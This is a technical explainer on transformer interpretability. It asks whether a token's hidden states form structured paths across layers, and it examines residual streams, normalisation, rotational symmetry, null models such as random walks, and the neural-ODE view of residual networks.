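# Whether transformer hidden states follow structured paths across layers

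## How a transformer carries a token's state from layer to layer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost every large language model in use today. It turns each piece of text, called a token, into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. A series of layers then changes that vector until it can be used to predict the next token. Researchers can study the vector after each layer separately, or they can treat the successive vectors as points along a path. The second approach belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and it assumes that the order of the vectors is informative.

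### Tokens, blocks and the running sum

Before a model processes a text, a separate program splits it into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary and looks up the embedding of each token in the text. Some models add a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), these vectors have hundreds of coordinates in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

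GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers, each made up of an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block.

The attention block moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. The weighted sum of the values, multiplied by an output matrix, is the block's contribution to the current token. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own matrices, and their contributions are added together. The MLP block works on each token separately. It maps the vector to a wider one (typically four times as wide), applies a nonlinear function to every entry and maps the result back to the original width.

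Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what was already there, so that for a whole layer

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l)),

where h(l) is the token's vector after layer l and f is everything the next layer adds. The attention output goes in first and the MLP block works on the sum, as the equations of Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, make explicit. Elhage and colleagues named the running vector the residual stream, and described it as a channel through which all layers communicate. The value of the stream for one token after a given layer is that token's state. The difference between its states at two successive layers is a step, and the ordered sequence of states from the embedding to the last layer is its depth path. Papers often call this path a trajectory, a name that treats depth as though it were time.

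The short formula leaves two things out. First, f is a different function at every layer, because every layer has its own weights. Second, f depends on more than the token's own state, since attention draws on the tokens before it. For the token in position t the full update is

h_t(l+1) = h_t(l) + f_l(h_1(l), ..., h_t(l)).

Two tokens could have the same state after layer 10 and still change differently in layer 11, because different words precede them. A token's current state alone is therefore not always enough to predict its state after the next layer.

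If one applies the update from the first layer to the last, the intermediate states cancel and leave

h(L) = h(0) + s(1) + s(2) + ... + s(L),

the embedding plus the sum of all the steps. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the same sum and take it as the justification for splitting a model's output into contributions from separate layers. The sum is no evidence of an organised path, however. Any list of vectors whatever equals its first member plus the successive differences. What is particular to the transformer is that the network really does compute those differences, one after another, as the outputs of identifiable parts. What a layer has added stays in the stream unless a later one removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do remove it, by adding the negative of something already present.

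### Normalisation, length and direction

Left alone, a running sum can become very large, so transformers also contain normalisation. The simplest common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector x by its length and multiplies by a constant:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖,

where d is the number of coordinates and ‖x‖ is the length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. Every vector comes out with length √d, and its direction does not change. An older version, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the coordinates from each of them. Both usually go on to multiply each coordinate by a learned gain.

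It matters a good deal where the normalisation sits. *DeepLoop* (2026) sets the two usual placements side by side, with g for a single block:

- pre-norm: x(new) = x + g(Norm(x))
- post-norm: x(new) = Norm(x + g(x))

The original 2017 transformer was post-norm. A post-norm model normalises the stream itself, so each layer rescales everything that came before it and the last state is not a plain sum of block outputs. A pre-norm model, now the more common design, normalises only the copy that enters each block and does not rescale the stream.

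In a pre-norm model, doubling the state that enters a block doesn't change the block's output, because normalisation removes the state's length first. But the model adds that output to the unnormalised state, so the state's length affects how much the update changes its direction. As Figliolia and Millidge (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, the same update can substantially rotate a short state but hardly affects a long one.

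They also explain why states tend to get longer with depth. When a model adds a step s to a state h, the new squared length is

‖h + s‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·s + ‖s‖²,

where h·s, the dot product, is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. If the step is perpendicular to the state, the middle term is zero and the state still grows. It shrinks only if the step points backwards strongly enough to outweigh the last term, and in a space of many dimensions successive steps are unlikely to keep doing so by chance. In the experiments of Figliolia and Millidge, standard models reached lengths up to 120 times those of a variant built to prevent the growth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) treats the growth as well known in pre-norm models and lists several earlier attempts to contain it, mostly by scaling down what enters or leaves each block.

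Late layers may turn the state only a little. One possible reason is that the prediction is nearly settled and these layers are refining it. Figliolia and Millidge allow for this but think that a good part of the effect is a by-product of adding each layer's output to the state. In their view, a late layer would need very large outputs to turn a long state vector, and standard training methods penalise the large weights that such outputs require. Both explanations predict similar changes in the state's direction, so measuring those changes alone would do little to distinguish them.

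After the last layer the model normalises once more and multiplies by an output matrix W, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, the dot product of its column with the normalised last state. The softmax function then raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which yields positive numbers that add up to one:

next-token probabilities = softmax(Norm(h(L)) · W).

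Length drops out here too. Only the direction of the last state affects the prediction.

Some recent models have given up plain addition. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that widens the stream into several parallel streams and mixes them at every layer, according to

X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l)),

where X holds all the streams and A, B and C are mixing matrices. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with a modified version of the scheme and four streams. A token in such a model has several vectors at each layer, and the difference between two layers includes the effect of the mixing as well as the output of the blocks. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) note in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. The depth path defined above makes the same assumption.

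### Why single coordinates have no guaranteed meaning

Because of a symmetry, nothing in the architecture makes the 300th coordinate of the stream stand for a particular feature, such as the grammatical number of a noun.

In a transformer that uses RMSNorm, applying any rotation R to all the hidden states changes their coordinates but can leave every next-token probability the same. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this by rotating the embeddings and adjusting the weights to match. Each block's input matrices first undo R, and its output matrices apply R at the end. Rotation preserves a vector's length, so it can be done before or after normalisation with the same result, and each block therefore works on the same values as before. Its output is rotated, and adding it to the rotated state gives the rotated sum. The model's final output matrix then undoes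 R. The proof also covers RMSNorm's learned gains, since they can first be folded into the neighbouring matrices.

The argument does not quite fit LayerNorm, because subtracting the average singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by also moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which leaves the model's output unchanged.

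The rotation has to be the same at every layer. Gong and colleagues trace this requirement to the addition, since a block's output and the state it is added to must be in the same coordinates for the sum to be correct. Without the addition, each layer could have its own rotation. Because the whole stream shares one coordinate system, the state at layer 10 can be meaningfully subtracted from the state at layer 11, and the lengths of a path's steps and the angles between them are the same in every equivalent version of the model.

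In trained models, some coordinates nonetheless behave differently from the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates reached extreme values. When they applied a random rotation to the trained model, the extreme values disappeared and the loss, the measure of prediction error, hardly changed, so the model's performance did not depend on them. They mainly suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its adjustments separately for each weight. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how Adam differs from plain gradient descent. If the parameters are rotated before training and the rotation is undone afterwards, plain gradient descent gives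 the same model as it would have without the rotation, whereas Adam gives a different one. In an experiment in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), a general rotation changed the matrix Adam produced by about a third of its size.

These outliers can distort measurements of a path. The 2023 paper cites reports of coordinates up to 20 times larger than any other. In a stream of 1,280 coordinates, one coordinate of that size makes up at least 23% of the squared length.

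### Cosine similarity, PCA and the Jacobian

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction, regardless of their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which gives 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity between two successive states is the adjacent cosine. Applied to two successive steps, it gives the cosine of the angle between them, called the turning angle. The adjacent cosine and the turning angle are easy to confuse, but they can behave quite differently.

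Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. It subtracts the average point, finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. If a few directions account for nearly all the variance, dropping the rest loses little information. Ashkboos and colleagues used PCA to compress models. They rotated the states onto their principal directions and deleted the minor ones, which removed up to a quarter of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on their test tasks.

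The Jacobian of a function is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output coordinate i changes as input coordinate j changes. Multiplying it by a small disturbance to the input closely approximates the resulting change in the output. For a block that adds its output g to the state, with the other tokens held fixed, the Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of g. The identity matrix passes the disturbance on unchanged, and the Jacobian of g adds the block's response to it. In a pre-norm model, g does not depend on the state's length, so a disturbance that only lengthens the state produces no response. The product of several blocks' Jacobians describes how a disturbance passes through all of them.

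### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the model has three layers. A token starts at (1, 0), and the layers add the steps (0, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 2).

| Layer | State | Length of state | Step into this layer | Step length | Turning angle | Adjacent cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | (1, 0) | 1.00 | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 2.24 | (0, 2) | 2 | – | 0.45 |
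| 2 | (3, 2) | 3.61 | (2, 0) | 2 | 90° | 0.87 |
| 3 | (3, 4) | 5.00 | (0, 2) | 2 | 90° | 0.94 |

The last state is the sum of the embedding and the three steps, (3, 4). If the vocabulary has two tokens and their scores are the two normalised coordinates, the scores are 0.85 and 1.13 and the probabilities are 43% and 57%. A last state of (6, 8) would give the same probabilities.

The path is a staircase with steps of equal length, each at right angles to the one before. The adjacent cosines rise from 0.45 to 0.94 even though the path is not straightening and the state is not settling. The first and third steps are the same vector, but the first turns the state by 63° and the third by only 19°, because the state is longer by then. Rotating the whole plane by 90° would move the states to (0, 1), (−2, 1), (−2, 3) and (−4, 3) but leave every length, angle and cosine in the table unchanged.

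PCA also makes the path look straighter than it is. The first principal direction of the four states accounts for 87% of their variance, although no two successive steps point the same way.

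## What it means for layer states to form a structured path

Researchers use the word "trajectory" for at least three different paths through a neural network. Evidence about one can be mistaken for evidence about another, and several papers on language models are easy to misread this way.

### Three paths under one name

A depth path follows one token's hidden state through the layers. A generation path connects the states of successive tokens at a single layer as the model processes or generates text. Training produces a third kind of path, made by the model's weights as each update changes them slightly. This path is not tied to any particular text.

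In *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories* (2023), Hosseini and Fedorenko studied generation paths, but their finding is easy to misread as being about paths across layers, because it compares the straightness of generation paths between layers. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) replicates the finding with 600 token sequences and Gemma-2-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model. The measurement is how straight a line the states of successive tokens form at each layer. The line straightens through the early layers, is straightest between layers 15 and 25, and bends again towards the last layers. The effect is weaker for random text.

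None of this implies that tokens move through the layers in straight lines. Suppose each layer adds its own vector, the same one for every token. The generation path then shifts as a whole and keeps the same shape at every layer, while the depth paths may be straight or zigzag, depending on how the added vectors line up. The two shapes therefore need separate measurements. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) measures both and reports that paths briefly straighten at the ends of sentences, from word to word and from layer to layer. Results for generation paths also depend on the layer. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports almost no persistence of direction from one word to the next at the layer that feeds the prediction.

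Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, argue that models represent sentences as functions of continuous time. Time here is position along the sentence, so their result is not evidence about whether states change smoothly with depth.

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) distinguishes horizontal trajectories, which follow the newest token from one generation step to the next at a fixed layer, from vertical trajectories, which follow a single token through the layers. Most of the paper's evidence that language models behave chaotically concerns horizontal trajectories. A model generating text repeatedly applies the same network to a changing context, and chaos theory has tools for repeated maps of this sort, such as the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run rate at which nearby paths separate. But a vertical trajectory passes only once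 through each of a few dozen layers, each with its own weights, so it has no long-run behavior.

In *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Li (2025) switch from the path across layers to the path across tokens partway through an argument. They write an equation of motion whose steps correspond to layers, and they assume that each layer changes the state by only a small fraction of its length. However, all three of their measures follow only the last layer's state across generated tokens. One of them, "state continuity", is the average distance between the last-layer states of successive tokens. To check the small-step assumption, they compare this distance with its value for the same tokens in shuffled order. A low value would show that successive tokens have last-layer states that are close together, but not that each layer changes the state only slightly.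 The measures may still be useful, since Zhang and colleagues report that they predict the quality of generated text across 1,080 runs.

The path of the weights during training also complicates the notation. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (Marion, Fermanian and colleagues, 2022) uses t for depth, whereas *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses s for depth and t for training time. In the second notation, the state is H(s, t). Varying s at a fixed t gives a depth path in a partly trained model, and varying t at a fixed s shows how training changes the state at one depth.

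### Five claims about depth paths

Here, a depth path is structured if its steps have regularities that a stated null model does not produce. A null model is a process without the claimed structure, such as a random walk, in which every step is independent of the others and of the current position. People have made at least five different claims that fit this definition. They are listed below in order of how much they would add to the snapshot view, the practice of analysing each layer's states separately. A later claim can hold even if an earlier one fails.

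**Successive states are close.** Each step is short compared with the state it starts from, or the adjacent cosine is near 1. The claim would be false if states in neighbouring layers were no more alike than states in distant layers. This condition is easy to meet. The staircase path in the two-dimensional example had an adjacent cosine of 0.94 despite turning a right angle at every step, and a random walk also meets the condition after enough steps.

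**Different inputs share a route.** Let s_i(l) be the step of token i into layer l, and m(l) the average of these steps over n tokens from different texts. The fraction of the movement that the tokens have in common is

share(l) = ‖m(l)‖² / (average of ‖s_i(l)‖²).

The share equals 1 if every token takes the same step and is about 1/n if the steps are unrelated and have no preferred direction. A share near 1/n at most layers would refute the claim. A high share needs further checking, because one extreme coordinate common to all tokens could produce it.

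**The next step is predictable from the current state.** The network computes every step, so some rule always predicts it. The claim is informative only if it restricts the rule, for instance to a linear map whose only input is the token's own state. A researcher would fit the rule on some texts and test it on others. If it predicted the steps at a layer no better than the average step at that layer does, the claim would be false. One rule that worked across many layers would be much stronger evidence of a law of motion than a separate rule for each layer.

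**Disturbed states return.** To test this, a researcher adds a small vector to a state at one layer, runs the remaining layers with and without the addition, and measures the distance between the two versions. The claim fails if the distance stays the same or grows. Angles are a poor substitute for distances in this test. If the original state is (10, 0) and the disturbed one is (10, 1), the angle between them is 5.7°. If a layer then adds (10, 0) to both, the angle falls to 2.9°, but the distance is still 1.

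**The path carries usable information that a single state lacks.** "Usable" means that a particular reader can use it, such as a classifier that has to tell whether the model's answer is correct. The claim is true if a classifier given several layers' states in order does better on new texts than an equally powerful one given only the best single layer, and false if it does no better. Several layers might also help even if their order doesn't matter, in which case the benefit would come from having more states.

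### Three imagined networks

Consider how these claims fare in three networks that nobody would build on purpose.

In one network, every layer adds zero to the residual stream. Another has 30 layers that perform unrelated tasks, such as recording which language the text is in or whether the word is a noun. Each layer reads only the original embedding and writes its result at right angles to everything already in the stream. The last is an ordinary network with one change: after each layer, a new random rotation changes the state's coordinate system, and the next layer undoes the rotation before computing anything.

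| Claim | Layers do nothing | Layers perform unrelated tasks | Coordinates rotated at each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive states are close | True | Increasingly true with depth | False |
| Inputs share a route | Undefined, as all steps are zero | Depends on how often the tasks give the same result | Can appear or vanish with the choice of rotations |
| Next step is predictable | Trivially true | True with one rule per layer, false with one rule for all | As before the rotations with one linear rule per layer, false with one rule for all |
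| Disturbed states return | False | False | As before the rotations |
| Path carries extra information | False | False, as the last state contains every earlier result | As before the rotations, if the reader can treat each layer separately |

A test of predictability should measure how well the change in the hidden state from one layer to the next can be predicted, rather than the next state itself. In a network whose layers do nothing, repeating the current state would predict the next one perfectly. Published results that score predictions of the state therefore need to be compared with a baseline that assumes no change.

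The unrelated tasks are harder to detect. Suppose that the embedding and all the steps have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. After layer l the state has length √(l+1), and the cosine between the states before and after that layer is √(l/(l+1)), which rises from 0.71 at the first layer to 0.98 at the thirtieth. On a plot, the state would seem to be gradually settling. But the 30 layers could run in any order and produce the same final state, because each layer reads only the embedding and the order of a sum doesn't matter. A good test of structure should reject this network, but a test that only checks whether adjacent states are close would accept it.

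The rotated network is a warning about any measurement that subtracts one layer's state from another's. In a space with thousands of dimensions a random rotation leaves a vector almost perpendicular to where it was, so the adjacent cosine drops to about zero although the network computes exactly what it did before. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, show that a close relative of this network can exist. If a residual network has no nonlinear functions, each layer simply multiplies the state by a matrix T(l) = I + W(l), where I is the identity matrix and W(l) holds the layer's weights. One can then pick an invertible matrix M(l) for each layer and replace T(l) with

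M(l) · T(l) · M(l−1)⁻¹.

If the first and last of these matrices are the identity, the inner states change from h(l) to M(l)·h(l) and the output stays the same.

Training can cause such a change. Jeong and colleagues trained a linear network with 16 layers to recognise handwritten digits, starting from very small weights. After one pass through the data, the directions that each layer's weight matrix amplified most were nearly the same in neighbouring layers. By the fifteenth pass, these directions had turned by 83° to 90°, differently in each layer. Accuracy dropped and then recovered, but the alignment did not return. When the layers contained ReLU, a nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero, the directions turned by only 15° to 31° and stayed aligned across layers. Rotating the layers of the trained linear network did not harm it, but rotating those of the ReLU network broke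 it. Transformers are nonlinear too, so their layers should keep to one coordinate system.

### The argument that a residual network is a flow

The best-known theoretical case for structured paths across layers starts from the fact that each layer adds its output to its input. Networks built this way are called residual networks. The design began in image recognition, and transformers adopted it. Marion, Fermanian and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues' 2018 paper on neural ordinary differential equations with popularising the idea that a residual network approximates a smooth flow, with depth corresponding to time.

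An ordinary differential equation (ODE) gives a velocity for every position and time, dH/dt = F(H, t), and a solution is the path of a point that always moves at that velocity. Euler's method approximates the solution by many short, straight steps:

H(t + 1/L) ≈ H(t) + (1/L) · F(H(t), t).

This looks just like a layer that adds its output to the state. For the resemblance to mean anything, though, four premises have to hold:

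1. Every layer adds its output to the state.
2. The output of a layer shrinks in proportion to 1/L as the number of layers L grows.
3. The weights vary smoothly with depth, so that layer k uses the value at k/L of some smooth function and neighbouring layers do nearly the same thing.
4. A small change in the state or the weights changes the layer's output only a little.

Under these assumptions, Marion, Fermanian and colleagues prove that the distance between the network's states and the solution of the ODE is at most a constant divided by L.

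The addition is built into the architecture, and most common layer functions meet the fourth premise. The premises about small outputs and smooth weights are less certain because the architecture enforces neither. Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* that nobody had verified them for trained networks. Evidence of short steps would not be enough on its own. In the network with unrelated tasks, the steps keep getting shorter relative to the state, but each added layer performs another task, so the path gets no closer to a curve.

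Even a sound version of the argument would establish less than people tend to infer from it. It would support closeness and, if F is simple enough, predictability. It would not show whether disturbed states return, since nearby solutions of an ODE can move apart as well as together. It also weighs against the claim that the path carries extra information. When F is well behaved, solutions that start at different points never meet, so the state at any depth determines the path both backwards and forwards. For a transformer, this applies to the states of all tokens taken together, since attention links them.

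### Two limits for very deep networks

If the weights do not vary smoothly across layers, the limit that a very deep network approaches depends on how its steps add up. L steps in nearly the same direction cover about L times the length of one step, so the total stays finite as L grows if each step shrinks like 1/L. Independent steps largely cancel, so their total grows only like √L and stays finite if each step shrinks like 1/√L.

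Marion, Fermanian and colleagues analyze this for untrained residual networks and find that the critical factor multiplying the layer outputs depends on the kind of weights.

| Weights across layers | Critical factor | If the factor shrinks faster with L | If it shrinks more slowly | Limit at the critical factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1/L | The last state is almost the first | The state grows without bound | Ordinary differential equation |
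| Independent | 1/√L | The last state is almost the first | The state grows without bound | Stochastic differential equation |

(For smooth weights, they prove the unbounded growth only in a linear model.) Using the wrong factor greatly changes how far the network moves the state. With independent weights, a factor of α and L layers, the average squared displacement from the first state to the last, relative to the squared length of the first, lies between (1 + α²/2)^L − 1 and (1 + α²)^L − 1. At α = 1/√L, these bounds approach 0.65 and 1.72 as L grows, so the network moves the state a distance comparable to its initial length. At α = 1/L and a thousand layers, the typical displacement is at most about 3% of that length. A network with standard, independent initial weights and the 1/L scaling used in the flow argument is therefore close to the imagined network that does nothing.

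A stochastic differential equation (SDE) describes motion with a continual random component. In the simplest model of Marion, Fermanian and colleagues there is nothing else, and the equation is

dH = √(2/d) · dB · σ(H),

where d is the number of coordinates, σ the layer's nonlinear function and B a matrix whose entries perform Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of a random walk. Both limits produce continuous paths, and closeness cannot distinguish between them. Turning angles can. As a network approaches an ODE, successive steps become nearly parallel. In the stochastic limit they remain close to perpendicular on average, however many layers there are.

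An untrained network has random weights, but every input passes through the same ones, so two tokens with similar states take similar steps. Tokens in an untrained network can therefore appear to share a route, which cannot happen if each token follows a separately drawn random walk. Tests for a shared route would benefit from comparing the model with an untrained network as well as with random walks.

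The theory doesn't apply directly to transformers because it assumes that a layer's output grows in proportion to the state, whereas a pre-norm block normalises its input first. If the outputs are independent and have constant length, the state's length grows with the square root of the number of layers, so a step at layer l is about 1/√l of the state's length. Normalisation would then bring late steps to roughly the size that the stochastic limit requires, without an explicit scaling factor. Marion, Fermanian and colleagues cite a similar observation about batch normalisation, a method from image recognition.

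The two limits are the ends of a continuous range. In networks of 1,000 layers, Marion, Fermanian and colleagues varied how strongly each layer's initial weights resembled those of nearby layers. As the resemblance increased, the critical factor moved gradually from 1/√L to 1/L. A trained network could lie anywhere in this range.

### What trained weights look like

Cohen and colleagues trained residual networks of many depths, some with more than 10,000 layers, and examined how the weights changed from layer to layer. They separated the weights into a smooth trend and a noisy remainder. The results differed for each of the three types of network they studied.

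With tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, the trained weights varied smoothly with depth and the noise was negligible. This is the most favourable result for the flow view, but the scaling differed from the one assumed. The factor in front of each layer shrank like L^−0.7, and the weights shrank as well. In the limit, the inputs to tanh become so small that it acts like a straight line, so the result is an ODE, dH/dt = A(t)·H + b(t), without the nonlinearity of the original network.

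With ReLU, the weights had both a trend and substantial noise. Removing the noise raised the training loss about tenfold on an artificial dataset. A stochastic differential equation would describe such a network better than an ordinary differential equation. Convolutional networks, the standard type for images, fitted neither type of equation. Their largest weights did not shrink with depth, and the measurements suggested that only a limited number of weights stay large in very deep networks. *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks*, a follow-up from 2022, reports that even the diffusive limit for trained weights differs from the one in earlier work on stochastic equations.

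None of these networks had attention, and Cohen and colleagues left out normalisation, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about language models. They do show that training need not produce smooth weights. Marion, Wu and colleagues later identified conditions under which it does, proving that a network which starts as a discretised ODE remains one throughout training. Their theorem requires the factor 1/L and initial weights that change only gradually with depth. For simplicity, their main proof starts with the same weights at every layer. Under those conditions, the weights of neighbouring layers differ by at most K/L, where K can grow exponentially with training time. The theorem does not cover the standard practice of drawing each layer's initial weights independently.

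Evidence from transformers is mixed. Marion, Fermanian and colleagues report that Bachlechner and colleagues let transformers learn the factor that multiplies each layer's output, and that the factors ended up near 1/L, which supports the premise that the outputs are small. But Cohen and colleagues cite Bachlechner and colleagues for evidence that imposing a factor of 1/L can reduce accuracy.

Jeong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the smoothness of the weights. For each weight matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer language model, they found the input direction that the matrix amplifies most and the output direction it maps that input to. They then compared these directions between neighbouring layers using the absolute cosine, which would be about 0.01 for random directions.

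| Matrix | Role | Direction compared | Average cosine between neighbouring layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Reads from the stream | Input | 0.82 |
| Key | Reads from the stream | Input | 0.77 |
| Value | Reads from the stream | Input | 0.13 |
| Attention output | Writes to the stream | Output | 0.89 |
| MLP gate | Reads from the stream | Input | 0.80 |
| MLP up | Reads from the stream | Input | 0.61 |
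| MLP down | Writes to the stream | Output | 0.70 |

Four of five other models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, had the same pattern. In Gemma-3-12B, the two writing matrices had little continuity.

These figures show that neighbouring layers of a transformer are more closely related than independently drawn ones, but they fall well short of the smoothness premise. A cosine of 0.82 corresponds to an angle of 35° between one layer and the next. The premise also concerns what happens as networks get deeper, which cannot be seen from a single 32-layer model. The measure ignores sign, so two layers that write along the same line in opposite directions count as perfectly aligned, even though their steps would cancel. Most importantly, the measure considers only one direction per matrix. In a 16-layer ReLU network, the average cosine was 0.96 for the leading input direction but only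 0.25 across all directions, weighted by their strength.

Jeong and colleagues attribute this to the addition, which gives neighbouring layers nearly the same error signal. In their ReLU network, the leading directions of these signals already agreed at 0.95 before the first update, while those of the weights agreed at 0.04. Training adds up many such signals, and the agreement between the weights' leading directions eventually reached 0.96. In this explanation, a trained weight matrix is an independent starting matrix plus an accumulated update that resembles the neighbouring layer's update. That would explain why only the leading directions line up, and it fits the mixture of trend and noise that Cohen and colleagues found with ReLU. When Jeong and colleagues started from weights close to zero, so that the update made up nearly all of the trained matrix, all directions became continuous.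 If large language models follow the same pattern, they are somewhere between the two limits, and their states have to be measured because the flow argument cannot predict how they move.

### The objection that one layer's states are enough

There is an argument that all such measurements, however they turn out, miss the point. Write H(l) for the states of all tokens after layer l. The remaining layers receive H(l) and nothing else, so

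H(L) = G_l(H(l)),

where G_l is the function that those layers compute together. Two texts that arrived at the same H(l) by different routes would have identical states from there on and identical predictions. Once H(l) is known, the earlier path adds nothing.

This argument is correct about cause and effect within one pass through the network, where earlier layers affect later ones only through what they leave in the residual stream. It needs a qualification when the model generates more text. At layer 5, the next token attends to earlier tokens' states at layer 5, so the early part of an earlier token's path across layers affects later tokens directly, even if no trace of it remains in that earlier token's state at higher layers.

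This argument against studying paths would also rule out studying individual hidden states. The embeddings also determine every later state, and the text determines the embeddings. By the same reasoning, anyone who has the prompt could learn nothing from any hidden state at any layer. Interpretability researchers study hidden states anyway, because working out what the model will do from the prompt alone would mean running the model. They care about how easily they can get at the information, which is a different question from whether it exists.

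Moreover, most studies of depth paths look at one token, whose state h(l) is only part of H(l). Suppose two tokens both reach the state (3, 4), one by the steps (0, 2), (2, 0), (0, 2) from the earlier example and the other by (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, 2). They started from the same embedding and passed through the same layers, so attention must have brought in different information for their paths to differ. The words around them therefore differ, and may push them apart again at the next layer. In this case the path contains information about the context that the state has lost. The same is true when one layer writes a piece of information into the stream and a later layer removes it.

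The method used to read a state also affects what can be recovered from it. A linear classifier can find only what a weighted sum of coordinates reveals. The full state at layer 20 may determine what was in the stream at layer 5, but through a function too complicated for such a classifier to learn from a few thousand examples. The same classifier could easily read that information from the state at layer 5.

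In both replies, whether the path provides extra information depends on what the observer can see and use. If the path helps only because a single-layer classifier sees one token or is too simple, the path's advantage should shrink when that classifier receives the states of all tokens at its layer, or becomes flexible enough to use the information it already receives.

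## What a random walk across layers would look like

To interpret a measurement of a hidden state's path across layers, we need to know what the same measurement would give for a path without structure. The usual comparison is a random walk. A transformer's forward pass is deterministic, so the same text and weights give the same states every time, apart from rounding. Calling its path random therefore means that an observer fails to find some regularity in it, which could mean any of at least three regularities.

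In a random walk across layers, the steps may be independent of one another, so that the direction of a token's step at layer 12 does not help predict its step at layer 13. A researcher can check this along a single path. The steps may instead be unpredictable from the state, so that tokens in similar states at layer 12 move differently. Checking that takes many tokens at the same layer. *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (Sarfati, Liu and colleagues, 2024) approximates paths across layers with a stochastic equation, in which the noise represents whatever the fitted rule cannot predict, even though the network computed all of it. The steps may also ignore the input, so that every token receives the same additions whatever the text is about.

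A path can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose each layer adds a fixed vector, drawn at random when the network was built. The steps are independent of one another and of the input, but they are the same for every token, so observing one token's path is enough to predict every step of another's. The definition of a random walk doesn't specify whether different tokens share the same steps.

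### Length, cosine and turning angle

Let a path start at the origin and take L steps of length 1, each in an independent direction with no preference for any part of the space. After l steps its squared length is

‖h(l)‖² = l + 2 · (sum of s(i)·s(j) over all pairs i < j).

Each dot product in the sum is the cosine of the angle between two unrelated directions. In d dimensions, it averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64 and the angle between any two steps is about 90°, with a standard deviation of 0.9°. The positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the state's length after l steps is very close to √l. After 32 steps, it is about 5.66, with a standard deviation of 0.06.

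The next step is also nearly perpendicular to the state, so the cosine between adjacent states is about √(l/(l+1)), as in the imagined network whose layers perform unrelated tasks.

| Steps taken | Length of state | Cosine with next state | Angle between the two states | Turning angle between steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 45° | 90° |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.95 | 18° | 90° |
| 20 | 4.47 | 0.98 | 13° | 90° |
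| 30 | 5.48 | 0.98 | 10° | 90° |

*Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) uses a line-shape score from a 2021 paper by Gai and Zhang. The score is the number of steps divided by the length of their sum, after each step is scaled to length one. For a straight line of L steps, the sum has length L and the score is 1. For a random walk, the sum has length √L, so the score is √L, or about 5.7 for 32 layers. A random walk would score 3.5 over 12 layers and 8.9 over 80, so a raw score means little without the model's depth.

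The score also reacts strongly to very weak alignment. If c is the average cosine over all pairs of steps, then

score = √L / √(1 + (L − 1)·c).

With 32 steps, an average cosine of 0.025 between steps lowers the score from 5.7 to 4.2, even though two steps with that cosine are 88.6° apart, or nearly perpendicular. The effect is large because the small agreements add up over 496 pairs of steps. A score above √L means that the steps partly cancel.

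A random walk can produce every number in the table without any organisation, which undermines a common argument for structured paths. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the last token's state in Llama-3.1-8B for 1,000 text samples. They recorded it before the attention block and before the MLP block in each layer, giving 64 points per path. For each coordinate, they then correlated its values at successive points across the samples. The correlations began above 0.8 and rose with depth, as did the cosine similarity between adjacent points. They call this continuity unexpected because single coordinates have no guaranteed meaning.

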